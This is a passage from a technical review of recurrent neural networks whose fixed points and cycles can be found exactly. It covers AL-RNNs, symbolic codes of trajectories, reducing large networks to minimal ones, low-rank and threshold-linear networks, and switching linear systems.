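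Since 2024, researchers have also used AL-RNNs for continual learning and for deriving control policies from reconstructed systems, according to *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026).

### Writing a trajectory as a sequence of regions

With so few regions, one can give each a symbol and record which region the network is in at each step. The resulting sequence is the trajectory's symbolic code. For example, the chaotic one-unit network from the previous section has slope 0.5 left of zero, slope s = −2.5 right of zero and constant 1. Starting from 0, it moves through 1, −1.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.0625 and 0.84 to −1.11. If 0 stands for "off" and 1 for "on", the code begins 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 0.

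The transition graph has a node for each region and an arrow wherever the network can step from one region to another or stay in the same one. In this example, arrows lead from "off" to "on", from "on" to "off" and from "on" back to itself. "Off" has no arrow to itself because, in the long run, every step in "off" is followed by one in "on".

Brenner and colleagues build the graph from a simulation of 100,000 steps, after discarding the first 1,000. The graph therefore contains only the regions and transitions that occurred in that run, and it may omit rare transitions or a region that contains another attractor. An auditor should also solve the fixed-point equation in the unvisited regions, which takes little work when P is small.

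### Three theorems about codes

The code discards almost everything about the state, so it is not obvious that it preserves the kind of behaviour. Brenner and colleagues prove that it does if the network does not diverge and no region's matrix has an eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1. They leave aside states that lie exactly on a border. Under these conditions:

- A trajectory converges to a fixed point if and only if its code ends in one symbol repeated for ever.
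- A trajectory converges to a p-cycle if and only if its code ends in a block of p symbols repeated for ever.
- A trajectory is aperiodic in the long run if and only if its code is aperiodic.

A converging trajectory has a repeating code because, once it is close enough to a cycle, it visits the same regions as the cycle in the same order.

For the converse, suppose the code repeats a block of p regions with matrices G₁, …, Gₚ. Each repetition then applies the same map, which multiplies the state by G = Gₚ⋯G₁ and adds a constant. If G has no eigenvalue of magnitude 1, this map has exactly one fixed point q. The difference between the state and q splits into a part that shrinks with every repetition and a part that grows. Because the trajectory stays bounded, the growing part must be zero. The state at the start of each repetition therefore converges to q, and the network settles into the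 cycle that passes through q. The theorem about aperiodic trajectories follows from the theorem about cycles.

The argument needs a condition on the product G, but the published theorems only restrict the individual matrices. In the one-unit network with s = −2, the slopes are 0.5 and −2. Neither has magnitude 1, but their product is −1. Starting from 0.8, the state follows a 4-cycle through −0.6, 0.7 and −0.4 back to 0.8, even though its code, on-off-on-off, repeats every two steps. Requiring that the products also have no eigenvalues of magnitude 1 repairs the theorem, and trained weights should rarely produce a magnitude of exactly 1.

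The published proof also relies on the claim that a non-diverging network cannot expand in every direction within a region. The one-unit network with s = −1.5 is a counterexample, since it expands in its only direction whenever the unit is on, yet stays bounded. The argument here does not use that claim.

None of this depends on P, so the theorems also apply to ordinary PLRNNs. Having few ReLUs makes the code short enough to read. But an observed code is always finite, so a block that has repeated for 10,000 steps could still stop repeating. To find out whether the repetition will last, one can insert the block's regions into the cycle formula, check that the resulting cycle actually exists, and compute its eigenvalues. This avoids searching through combinations of regions, but it works only for cycles that a simulation approaches.

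### Two regions for Rössler, three for Lorenz

The chaotic Rössler system consists of three equations with a single nonlinear term. Brenner and colleagues reproduced the structure of its attractor with one ReLU and therefore two linear regions. In one region, trajectories spiral outwards from an unstable fixed point. Eventually they cross into the other region, which sends them back after about half a turn. The spiral drives neighbouring trajectories apart, and the return keeps them within bounds. Two is the smallest number of regions that can work, because a single linear region cannot produce chaos.

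Two ReLUs were enough for Lorenz-63, and the network used only three of its four regions. Each of the attractor's two lobes lies in its own region, where trajectories spiral around an unstable fixed point. The region between them contains a saddle that sends trajectories to one lobe or the other. Amaral, Letellier and Aguirre constructed piecewise-linear versions of both systems by hand in 2006, and the trained networks closely matched them.

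The result was also repeatable across 20 trainings. The transition graphs were identical, the regions covered almost the same parts of the attractor, and the fixed points and largest eigenvalues differed little. Some of this agreement is expected, because a single ReLU creates only one boundary, which leaves less to vary, and any two accurate models of a system should agree on its fixed points. The agreement on the boundaries is more informative, because the equations of these systems contain no boundaries.

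Networks with more ReLUs also concentrate their activity in a few regions. A network with ten ReLUs, trained on the Rössler system, visited 45 of its 1,024 regions, and four of these contained 80 per cent of the trajectory. Most of the regions in such a network cover the part of the attractor where trajectories rise out of the flat spiral and the nonlinear term has the most effect.

### Heartbeats and brain scans

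Brenner and colleagues then applied AL-RNNs to recordings of real systems, whose equations are unknown. An AL-RNN with 100 units, two of them ReLUs, again used three regions when trained on a human electrocardiogram. Its Lyapunov exponent was 1.96 per second, compared with 2.19 for the recording. One region covered the rising parts of the signal, another the falling parts, and the third the Q wave, a brief dip just before the main spike of each heartbeat. The largest eigenvalue was about 1.34 in the Q-wave region and 1.02 in the other two, so the network's dynamics expand far more strongly during the Q wave.

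After each Q wave, the activity of one ReLU unit fell far below zero and then recovered. Brenner and colleagues compare this to the electrical discharge and recovery of the wall between the heart's lower chambers, which the electrocardiogram does not show directly. In several successful training runs, they found that the model assigned the Q wave to its own region. The region is therefore a stable feature of the model, but its link to the heart wall is based on a similarity between curves.

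The brain-imaging results are weaker. The data came from people performing three cognitive tasks, with 20 signals per person and only 360 time points. Networks with three ReLUs often produced activity that resembled the recordings reasonably well. In one such network, the most visited region had a stable virtual fixed point that lay inside the second most visited region. Trajectories moved towards this point, crossed into the second region, and then spiralled away from an unstable fixed point in that region until they returned to the first. The virtual fixed point therefore helped produce the chaos, even though the network could never settle there.

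With two ReLUs, the network could not reproduce the long-term activity by itself, so Brenner and colleagues reset its output units to the data every seven time steps. Its four regions then often coincided with the four stages of the experiment (three tasks, and one stage of rest and instructions). Assigning each region to a stage classified 78 per cent of time points correctly. This figure needs careful interpretation, because they chose the best-fitting assignment and had trained the two ReLU units to help predict the stage. But the training did not require the stages to line up with the regions' borders, so the alignment is still of some interest.

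### What the smallest models give up

The minimal models of the Rössler and Lorenz systems reproduce the attractor's basic structure, but not its full shape or timing. Brenner and colleagues measure the error in shape with a divergence that compares how often the model and the data visit each part of the state space. Zero is a perfect match, and they regard values below 1 as close agreement. For the Rössler system, they needed ten ReLUs to reduce the divergence to 0.08.

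This loss comes from using so few ReLUs. The AL-RNN design itself is competitive with other models, as its median divergences show:

| Data | AL-RNN | Shallow PLRNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.0 | 4.3 | 15.2 |
| Lorenz-96, 20 variables | 1.64 | 1.68 | 5 |
| Brain waves, 64 channels | 2.6 | 2.1 | 30 |

The AL-RNN and the shallow PLRNN had almost the same number of parameters in each comparison, while the LSTM had more.

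Brenner and colleagues choose P, the number of nonlinear units, by increasing it until the error stops falling much. On Lorenz-63, the error dropped sharply at two ReLUs and rose slightly at three. Penalising nonlinear units during training also led to two ReLUs. They acknowledge that neither method proves that a model of measured data is minimal, and that some systems may not have a simple piecewise-linear form.

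### How many regions a set of fixed points requires

Tamura and Tanaka give a lower limit on P, the number of ReLUs, for a network that has to reproduce Q separate fixed points, none of them on a border between regions. Unless a region's matrix has an eigenvalue of 1, the region can contain only one fixed point, so the network needs at least Q regions. P must therefore be at least log₂ Q, rounded up. For example, 5 fixed points need at least three ReLUs, 9 need at least four, and 27 need at least five.

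Lorenz-63 has three fixed points, so any network that reproduces them all needs three regions and two ReLUs. Brenner and colleagues found a model of this size, which therefore cannot be simplified further without losing a fixed point.

Models cannot always reach this limit, because some regions contain no fixed point but are still needed to steer trajectories from one part of the attractor to another. Tamura and Tanaka's smallest models of the Dadras system, a chaotic system with five fixed points, used six regions.

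### Training a large network and simplifying it

A network with enough ReLUs may still fail to learn the right dynamics. Tamura and Tanaka therefore train a larger AL-RNN first, which they call the parent, and then remove nonlinearities from it:

1. Train a parent with 20 units, ten of them with a ReLU.
2. Simulate it, draw its transition graph, and calculate which regions contain fixed points.
3. Make one ReLU linear. This merges any two regions that differ only in whether that unit is on.
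4. Reject the change if it merges two regions with different fixed points. Otherwise, continue by making another ReLU linear, until every permissible set of units has been tried.
5. Select the simplified networks with the fewest regions and retrain them.

For example, suppose a parent with three ReLUs has fixed points in the regions 000, 001 and 110, where each digit shows whether a unit is on. Making the third unit linear would remove the last digit and merge 000 with 001, so the procedure does not allow this change. Making the first unit linear leaves 00, 01 and 10, which are still distinct. Neither of the remaining ReLUs can then be made linear, because a single ReLU would give only two regions for three fixed points.

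Once two fixed points fall into the same merged region, making more units linear cannot separate them, so the search can abandon that branch. With ten ReLUs there are at most 1,024 sets to consider, and the search took a median of 0.2 seconds, compared with 10.2 seconds for 14 ReLUs. The time grows quickly with the number of ReLUs but does not depend directly on the number of linear units.

A merged graph only describes the intended dynamics, so the network must be retrained to produce them. Replacing a ReLU with a linear unit changes nothing when the ReLU is on, but when it is off, the linear unit outputs a negative number instead of zero. A fixed point at which the ReLU was off will therefore usually move or disappear.

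The simplified network starts with the parent's weights, and Tamura and Tanaka phase in the change gradually. For each selected unit they replace the ReLU with

(1 − a) max(0, x) + a x,

and raise a from 0 to 1 over the first 200 of 2,000 training epochs (or the first 200 of 2,000 optimisation steps on memory tasks). During retraining, they also push the network to follow the parent's states and to match the on/off pattern of the ReLUs that remain.

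### Results of the reduction

Tamura and Tanaka tested the method on the Dadras system, the flip-flop memory task and three versions of the Chua system, which models a chaotic electronic circuit. The Chua attractors have three, four or five scrolls (spirals). For each test, they trained 30 parent networks and also directly trained 30 small networks of each size.

| Target | Fixed points | Success, direct training | Success, reduction and retraining |
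|---|---|---|---|
| 3-scroll Chua | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 4-scroll Chua | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| 5-scroll Chua | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% |
| 2-bit memory | 9 | 48% | 92% |
| 3-bit memory | 27 | 29% | 78% |

For the chaotic systems, a network succeeds if it visits the right number of fixed-point regions and has the minimal number of regions overall (six for Dadras). For the memory tasks, it must have exactly one stable fixed point near each correct memory state and no other stable fixed points. Parents that yielded no suitable simplified network count as failures.

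Parents that yielded no candidate for retraining account for most of the failures on the Chua systems. For 3-scroll Chua, 26 of the 30 parents yielded a candidate, so the success rate could not exceed 87 per cent, and the actual rate was 82 per cent. For 4-scroll Chua, 16 parents yielded a candidate, which set a limit of 53 per cent, and the actual rate was 49 per cent. Only five parents yielded candidates for 5-scroll Chua and eight for Dadras, which set limits of 17 and 27 per cent. In these two harder cases, retraining also failed for about half of the candidates when each parent is weighted equally.

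Success by this definition does not guarantee that the fixed points are in the right places. Tamura and Tanaka therefore measured the share of the target's fixed points that had a counterpart in the retrained network within a quarter of the smallest distance between any two target fixed points. This share was 99 per cent for 3-scroll Chua, 96 per cent for 4-scroll, 81 per cent for 5-scroll and only 22 per cent for Dadras. The Dadras parents already had many misplaced fixed points, which the reduction could not correct. Directly trained networks with more ReLUs almost always had the right number of fixed points for this system, but only about 60 per cent of those points were in the right place.

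On the memory tasks, the successful networks had all their stable states in the right places. Tamura and Tanaka compared the networks' unstable fixed points with those of an arrangement in which every bit has its own separate memory. The retrained networks reproduced 55 per cent of these points for two bits and 41 per cent for three. This is not necessarily a fault, since a network can remember three bits with a different arrangement of saddles. The smallest successful networks had four ReLUs for two bits and six for three, the same number as separate copies of the two-ReLU memory from the first section would use.

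### Why the reduction works

Which units become linear affects how well a small network does, even when it starts from the weights of a good large one. Tamura and Tanaka showed this by making the same number of ReLUs linear in the same parents but choosing sets that their procedure had not selected. With gradual retraining and no guidance from the parent, success fell from about 80 to 21 per cent on 3-scroll Chua and from 97 to 23 per cent on 3-bit memory.

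How the units are made linear also matters, at least for chaotic systems. When Tamura and Tanaka made the selected units linear all at once, without guidance, the success rate on 3-scroll Chua was 14 per cent, lower than for direct training. Making the change gradually raised it to 74 per cent. On the memory tasks, the abrupt change worked about as well as the gradual one.

Retrained networks generally had larger errors than their parents, but on the chaotic systems they had smaller errors than small networks trained directly. Retraining could also rearrange the transition graph. In three examples, the simplified graph contained loops, but the retrained network moved along a simple chain of regions. The retrained network therefore does not explain its parent. To benefit from the retrained network's simplicity, an auditor has to deploy that network and accept its generally larger error.

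The method takes less computing time than searching for a small network directly, even when the time to train 30 parents is included. For 4-scroll Chua, Tamura and Tanaka estimate an expected 94 hours of computing to reach a first success, against 331 hours for direct training that starts from the lower limit on P. For 3-scroll Chua the difference is small, at 105 against 111 hours.

All these tests used simulated data from systems with known fixed points. On measured data, one would have to infer the right number of regions from the parents. Tamura and Tanaka tried this by taking the most common number of regions among the permissible simplifications. This gave the right answer for 3- and 4-scroll Chua, but for 5-scroll Chua it gave 11 instead of 9.

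### What training alone can find

The Dadras result shows that a simple model can exist even if training never finds it. Direct training failed at every size that Tamura and Tanaka tested, but some of their reduced networks met the same criterion. Failure to train a network with P ReLUs is therefore weak evidence that the system needs more. Similarly, choosing P where the error levels off gives a number of ReLUs with which training succeeds, but the smallest sufficient number may be lower.

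Training favours a kind of simplicity. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks that have to reproduce a number after a delay. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds a solution with a rank-one connection matrix, in which a single slowly decaying pattern of activity holds the number. Other solutions pass the number along a chain of many patterns, which requires larger weights but less activity overall.

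Both solutions are linear, so each has only one region. Small weights and low rank are therefore a different kind of simplicity from having few regions, and a preference for one does not guarantee the other. The two kinds are somewhat related, because a low rank also limits how many fixed-point equations an analyst has to solve. But a designer who wants a network with few regions has to limit the number of ReLUs explicitly.

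Agreement between separately trained networks does not prove that their solution is the only one. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that, among networks trained on the same task, the arrangement of fixed points varied far less than the patterns of activity did. But *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that such agreement can come from the training method. On a task that requires adding up one of two signals depending on context, ordinary training consistently produced line attractors. When the training penalised similarity to those solutions, networks solved the task with oscillations instead.

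Even ordinary training can produce different mechanisms for the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes qualitatively different solutions to each task it examines, and reveals them partly by testing the networks outside their training conditions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) finds that the initial weights can determine which of several mechanisms a network learns for the same task.

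Reconstruction constrains a network more than most tasks do, because the data specify how the state moves as well as the final answer. This may partly explain why the 20 Rössler and Lorenz networks agreed so closely. An auditor has less reason to expect such agreement among networks trained on a task, and so should analyse the particular copy that will be used.

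## Other recurrent designs that can be analysed

An AL-RNN has few regions because it has few ReLUs. A network with a ReLU on every unit can also have few regions if the connections between units follow a simple enough pattern.

### Low-rank networks

Suppose that N units influence each other only through R shared signals. Each signal is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, and each unit receives a weighted sum of the signals. The connection matrix then has rank R, and without external input the network follows

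dx/dt = −x + U Vᵀ φ(x).

Here x contains the N activities, φ applies a ReLU with its own threshold to each of them, and U and V have N rows and R columns. The recurrent input is always a combination of the columns of U. Any other part of the state receives no input and decays to zero, so every fixed point has the form x = Uz, where z contains only R numbers. These follow

dz/dt = −z + Vᵀ φ(Uz).

Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary in the space of z. If R is 2, the boundaries are N lines in a plane. The nth line crosses the earlier ones in at most n − 1 points, which divide it into at most n pieces, and each piece cuts one existing region in two. The number of regions is therefore at most

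1 + 1 + 2 + … + N = 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2,

which grows like N². In R dimensions, the same argument gives growth like N^R. A rank-2 network with 128 units has at most 8,257 regions to check, compared with 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, on/off patterns.

*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, by Pals and colleagues, turns this count into a procedure. For a rank-2 network, it works as follows:

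1. For every pair of units, calculate the point where their boundaries cross.
2. Record the on/off patterns of the four regions around that point.
3. Solve the fixed-point equation for each distinct pattern and keep the solutions that lie in their own region.

For 128 units, this means solving about 16,000 small linear problems, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Parallel boundaries, or several boundaries crossing at one point, need extra steps but are unlikely after training.

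Pals and colleagues applied the procedure to a 128-unit network trained to remember one of eight directions after a brief cue, and found 17 fixed points. A ring of eight stable points and eight saddles around one unstable point would give this number. The complete list allowed a test that had been missing for large networks, of whether SCYFI finds every fixed point, and SCYFI did not. Pals and colleagues suspect that random on/off patterns keep leading SCYFI to the same few regions. The search improved when they drew the starting patterns only from those that can occur.

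The computation needed rises steeply with the rank. With 128 units, rank 3 allows about 350,000 regions and rank 5 about 276 million. The method is therefore useful only if a low rank is enough for the data, and for some recordings it is. On the 64-electrode recording for which Hess and colleagues needed 16 states, Pals and colleagues matched their accuracy with three. Their model of rat brain cells, also with three dimensions, was trained only on the cells' spikes but produced a rhythm at the same frequency as the surrounding electrical field. For a monkey reaching through mazes under 108 conditions, however, they used 36 dimensions, which allows at least 2^36 regions, or about 69 billion.

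The three-dimensional model of the electrode recording succeeds partly because it adds random noise at every step. The irregularity of the signal comes from this noise in the three-dimensional model, but from chaos in the 16-state model. The fixed points of the smaller model describe it with the noise switched off, so they can explain only the part of the activity that isn't modelled as random.

### Threshold-linear networks

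In some networks, a diagram of the connections is enough to find the fixed points. Curto and Morrison, in *Graph Rules for Recurrent Neural Network Dynamics*, survey a family of threshold-linear networks, which follow

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + max(0, Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + θ).

All units receive the same positive drive θ and inhibit each other with one of two strengths. An arrow from j to i in the diagram means weak inhibition, Wᵢⱼ = −1 + ε, and a missing arrow means strong inhibition, Wᵢⱼ = −1 − δ. In *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks* (2018), Curto, Geneson and Morrison proved rules that hold for any positive δ and any ε between 0 and δ/(1 + δ), apart from rare borderline values.

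One of these rules concerns a set of m units in which each unit receives exactly d arrows from the others. If only these units are active, they can all have the same activity c, which must satisfy

c = θ − c[d(1 − ε) + (m − 1 − d)(1 + δ)].

A unit outside the set that receives k arrows from it has a total input of θ − c[k(1 − ε) + (m − k)(1 + δ)]. Using the first equation to replace θ, this becomes

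c[(k − d)(ε + δ) − δ].

If k is at most d, the input to the outside unit is negative and the unit stays off. If k is d + 1, the input is cε, which is positive, so the unit switches on and the fixed point does not exist. The set therefore supports a fixed point exactly when no outside unit receives more than d arrows from it.

In one example, three units form a ring, with arrows from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and unit 1 also sends an arrow to a fourth unit. With the standard values ε = 0.25, δ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the ring alone has a fixed point at which each unit's activity, c, is 4/13. Unit 4 receives one arrow, the same number as each ring unit, so its input is −2/13 and it stays off. The ring's fixed point is therefore also a fixed point of the full network. Unit 4 alone supports another, because it sends no arrows. Other rules show that the only remaining fixed point has all four units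 active. A second arrow, from 2 to 4, would raise unit 4's input to 1/13 and switch it on, and both fixed points that involve the ring would disappear.

Curto and Morrison simulated a four-unit network whose fixed points have the same three sets of active units. When it started near the ring's unstable fixed point, it settled into a cycle in which the three ring units became active in turn. From another starting point, it settled at the fixed point with only unit 4 active. The fixed point with all four units active lies on the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

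The rules for fixed points are theorems, but predictions about attractors are less certain. Curto and Morrison predicted the attractors of all 9,608 networks with five units from their fixed points, and were right for all but 22. They had also conjectured that at every stable fixed point, each pair of active units is connected by arrows in both directions. Geneson (2026) disproved this in *A six-neuron counterexample to the target-free clique conjecture*, with a network that has a stable fixed point at which all six units are active, even though some arrows between them are missing. Geneson also proved that the conjecture holds for n units, with n at least 3, if ε is at most δ/(δ + n − 2). For six units and δ = 0.5, that means an ε of at most 0.11, less than half the standard value. An auditor of a six-unit network should therefore solve the fixed-point equations for all 63 possible sets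 of active units, which takes a computer almost no time.

Geneson (2025), in *Stable non-minimal fixed points of threshold-linear networks*, disproved another conjecture about stable fixed points in networks with arbitrary inhibition strengths. The counterexample is a three-unit network that can settle with either all its units active or only the second active.

The restriction to two connection strengths makes this family easy to study but hard to train, because ordinary training adjusts each weight separately and would soon produce more than two strengths. The family is better suited to designing small circuits than to fitting data.

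### Switching linear systems

A switching linear system has a separate variable, the switch k, which selects one of K linear updates:

x(t+1) = Aₖ x(t) + bₖ + noise.

The data do not include the switch, so the fitting procedure has to infer it along with the state. In the classical version, the next value of the switch depends only on the present one. In *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2016), Linderman, Blei and colleagues let it depend on the state as well, with flat borders between the areas where each update is likely. They tested this on a simulated point that travels round an oval track under four updates. The new model recovered the four updates and reproduced the laps. The classical model's switching did not depend on the point's position, so it generated very different paths. The linear model that Smith and colleagues trained alongside a recurrent network belongs to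 the same family.

Finding the fixed points requires solving only K equations, one for each update, and the modeller chooses K. The solution for update k is (I − Aₖ)⁻¹bₖ. The system can stay there only if the switch stays at k, but the switch is random and may change. An exact catalogue of fixed points therefore describes a simplified system that has no noise and always uses the most likely update.

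Even this simplified system can jump at a border, which a PLRNN cannot do. In a PLRNN, the matrices on the two sides of a border differ only in how they treat the activity of the unit that is switching. That activity is zero at the border, so both matrices give the same next state. In a switching system the updates are independent of each other. For example, take

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 1 if x(t) ≤ 0

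x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 1 if x(t) > 0.

The two candidates, 2 and −2, are both virtual. The state approaches a 2-cycle between 2/3 and −2/3, so the system switches updates at every step. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes such rapid switching near borders as an unnatural artefact of these models. A continuous update that keeps the state within a fixed interval must have a fixed point, so finding none would show that the search had failed. This system's update has jumps, and it has no fixed point even though the state stays between −2 and 2, so finding none here doesn't show that the search failed.

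### Continuous-time piecewise-linear networks

Nerve cells, hearts and the weather change continuously, and measurements of them often come at irregular intervals. In a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Brändle and colleagues therefore developed a continuous-time PLRNN. It uses the same right-hand side as an AL-RNN, but as a rate of change:

dz/dt = A z + W Φ(z) + h.

In a region with matrix G = A + WD, setting the state's derivative to zero gives z* = −G⁻¹h. As in discrete time, this is a real fixed point only if it lies in that region. With P ReLUs there are 2^P such equations, and SCYFI can search among them.

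Limit cycles, the continuous-time counterpart of k-cycles, are harder to find. Within a region, each unit's activity is a constant plus a sum of exponentials in time, so a formula gives the state at any moment until the trajectory reaches a border. Finding that time means solving for when a ReLU unit's activity first becomes zero. This is easy with one exponential (2e⁻ᵗ − 1 reaches zero at t = ln 2), but a sum of several generally needs a numerical search.

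A limit cycle that crosses r regions and starts on a border has M − 1 unknown coordinates and r unknown travel times. The border crossings provide r equations, and the requirement that the trajectory return to its starting point provides another M − 1. Brändle and colleagues solve these equations numerically, starting from a guess of the regions and times. Their method can find both stable and unstable cycles, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all. Cycles are harder to calculate in continuous time than in a discrete PLRNN, where those for a known sequence of regions can be calculated by linear algebra alone.

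Brändle and colleagues compared their network with neural ODEs, in which a neural network gives the rate of change and a numerical solver computes the trajectory in small steps. The table shows the median mismatch in attractor shape (zero is a perfect match) and the mean training time. For the Lorenz system, all models had ten ReLUs, and the neural ODE used its most accurate solver.

| Model | Lorenz-63, mismatch | Lorenz-63, training time | Irregularly sampled nerve-cell model, mismatch |
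|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 0.28 | 175 s | 0.27 |
| Continuous-time PLRNN | 0.35 | 36 s | 0.26 |
| Discrete-time PLRNN | 0.23 | 5 s | 4.3 |

The continuous-time PLRNN was about as accurate as the neural ODE and trained about five times faster. A neural ODE with the simplest solver trained almost as fast, but at least four of its ten runs diverged. On regularly spaced data, the discrete PLRNN was by far the fastest and at least as accurate. It failed on the irregular data, where Brändle and colleagues had to fill the gaps by interpolation.

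The neural ODEs in this comparison also used ReLUs, and SCYFI could calculate their fixed points too. The main advantages of the new network are therefore its training speed and the explicit formula within each region. Adding ReLUs reduces the speed advantage, because each one creates another border to watch for. Numerical errors in the eigenvalue calculation also occasionally stop training.

### Networks that are certain to settle

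Instead of analysing a network after training, a designer can choose a form that guarantees it will settle. The best-known example is the Hopfield network of 1982, whose units take the values 1 and −1. Each unit takes the sign of its total input, Σⱼ Wᵢⱼsⱼ − θᵢ. If the connections are symmetric, with Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ, and no unit connects to itself, the part of the energy

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ θᵢsᵢ

that depends on unit i is −sᵢ times its total input. Updating the unit makes this product as low as possible, so the energy never rises. Since there are only finitely many states, the network must eventually stop. But this requires updating one unit at a time. If two units copy each other simultaneously, (1, −1) becomes (−1, 1) and then (1, −1) again, for ever.

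Curto and Morrison (2023), in the extended version of *Graph rules for recurrent neural network dynamics*, give a similar energy function for threshold-linear networks with symmetric inhibition. In both cases, the energy function rules out oscillations and chaos. This suits a network that restores damaged images but not one that has to produce a rhythm or a sequence. With asymmetric connections, Curto and Morrison built a network that cycles through the leg movements of two gaits. They also describe another such network, with seven layers of ten units, that could store telephone numbers using a separate cycle for each of the ten million seven-digit numbers. Even in a symmetric network, the energy function doesn't identify the states where the network can settle, and there may be exponentially many.

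Contraction is a stronger guarantee that any two trajectories receiving the same input approach each other, as they do in the PLRNNs that SCYFI's linear-time theorem covers. A contracting network has one fixed point under constant input and no permanent memory. It can still follow an oscillating input, which makes contraction attractive for filters and some controllers.

### Linear state-space layers

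A linear state-space layer has no nonlinearity in its recurrence:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t).

For a linear recurrent layer with update xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Bu and constant input u, the only fixed point is (I − A)⁻¹Bu, unless A has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, in which case there is either no fixed point or a continuous set of them. Solving one equation therefore replaces the search for fixed points, and the eigenvalues of A show how long the layer retains each part of its input. By itself, the layer can produce only the limited range of dynamics available to any linear network.

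Networks built from these layers can do more because they place nonlinear functions between the layers and often add gates, which make A and B depend on the input. A gated layer with one unit can store a bit. When a pulse arrives, the gate sets A to 0 and the state becomes 1 or −1. Otherwise A is 1 and the state stays the same. But the layer doesn't correct errors. If a disturbance moves the state from 1 to 0.9, it stays there, whereas the ReLU-based memory from the first section would return to 1. If the gate only brings A to 0.999 instead of 1, the stored value halves in 693 steps.

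A stack of such layers also settles to a fixed point under constant input, provided that each gate depends only on the layer below and all eigenvalues have a magnitude below 1. As the first layer settles, its output approaches a constant, so the second layer settles too, and so on up the stack. This holds even with continuous nonlinear functions between the layers. The argument fails when the stack's output is fed back as its next input, as when a language model built from these layers generates text.

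### Equations that can be read but not solved

SINDy, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016, aims for an understandable model by using as few terms as possible. It chooses them from a list of candidates, such as x, y, xy and x², to fit the measured rates of change. For a system like Lorenz-63, the result can be three short equations that a physicist could recognise.

Short equations do not always have simple solutions. The equation dx/dt = x⁵ − x − 1 has a fixed point near 1.167, but no formula using only arithmetic and roots gives its exact value. A numerical method finds it easily because there is only one variable. A system of M quadratic equations in M variables can have up to 2^M separate fixed points, which is also the number of regions in a PLRNN with M ReLUs. Finding the quadratic system's fixed points requires solving coupled polynomial equations, while finding those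 of a PLRNN requires solving only a linear equation for each region.

| Design | Fixed points under constant input | Work to find them all | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank ReLU network | Possibly many | Number of equations grows like N^R | Dynamics in more than R dimensions |
| Two-strength threshold-linear network | Possibly many | Graph rules, or up to 2^n − 1 equations | Free choice of weights |
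| Switching linear system, noise removed | Usually at most K | K equations | Continuity at borders |
| Continuous-time PLRNN | Usually at most 2^P | 2^P equations | Cycles by linear algebra |
| Symmetric network with an energy function | Possibly many | Can grow exponentially | Oscillations and chaos |
| Contracting network | Exactly one | One run | Permanent memory |
| Linear state-space layer | One, unless an eigenvalue is 1 | One equation | Separate attractors |
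| SINDy with M quadratic equations | Usually at most 2^M | Coupled polynomial equations | A linear equation for each candidate |

SINDy also needs the right terms in its list and measurements of the right variables. According to Pals and colleagues, the method of Hess and colleagues outperformed SINDy on several reconstruction tasks. When SINDy finds the correct equations, a scientist can compare them directly with known physical laws, which is much harder with the weights of a PLRNN. But an engineer who needs to know every state in which a controller can get stuck is better off with equations that a computer can solve completely, even if nobody can interpret their coefficients.

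## What the analysis shows about networks trained on tasks

Most of the trained networks in the last four sections imitate a system, such as a heart or a chaotic circuit, so researchers can compare their fixed points with those of the original. A network that learns a task has no such original. In a study whose final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026, Brenner and Koppe trained AL-RNNs on about ten tasks and varied P, the number of ReLU units, from zero to all of them. If performance jumps when P rises from 0 to 1, the task probably needs a computation that a linear network cannot do, and researchers can tell when that computation happens from the regions the network visits.

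### How the experiments work

A network that performs a task receives an input s(t), so the AL-RNN update has an extra term C s(t), where the matrix C distributes the input over the units. The input shifts the state, but it changes the matrix that multiplies the state only when it pushes a ReLU unit across zero, which moves the state into another region.

Each network had one recurrent layer of 10 to 100 units, or up to 128 for the largest task. Its answer was a weighted sum of the units' activities. This readout is linear, so any nonlinear step had to happen in the recurrent layer or in an encoder that prepared the input. For film reviews, the encoder was a small nonlinear network that processed word vectors. For images and speech, it was a stack of convolutional layers, which detect short local patterns. Tasks with a few discrete symbols needed no encoder.

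During training, Brenner and Koppe added a penalty that Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems with multiple time scales and long-range dependencies*. For half of the units, it pushes each unit's connection to itself towards 1, and its other incoming connections and its constant towards 0. A unit with exactly these values keeps a running total of its input for ever. The penalty therefore favours slow directions, so a slow direction in the trained network is partly a result of how the network was trained.

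### Running totals

The first task was to classify IMDB film reviews, cut to 128 words, as positive or negative. Networks with 100 ReLUs were not significantly more accurate than networks with none (p = 0.20). In the network that Brenner and Koppe analysed, one eigenvalue was close to 1 and the others were much smaller. The corresponding direction accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in the state. The state moved sharply at words such as "worst" and "terrible" and hardly at all in between. This is the same mechanism as in the 2019 sentiment study. The penalty acts on half the units, so it cannot explain why only one direction stayed slow.

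A network without ReLUs is simple enough to describe completely. The encoder turns each word into a vector, and the network adds up these vectors with weights that depend only on how long ago each word came. Its output is therefore a sum of separate scores, one per word, so "not" cannot reverse the score of "good". Networks with ReLUs could learn such reversals, but if they did, the reversals were too rare to raise accuracy noticeably. This fits the earlier result that a bag-of-words classifier beat all four recurrent networks on IMDB reviews.

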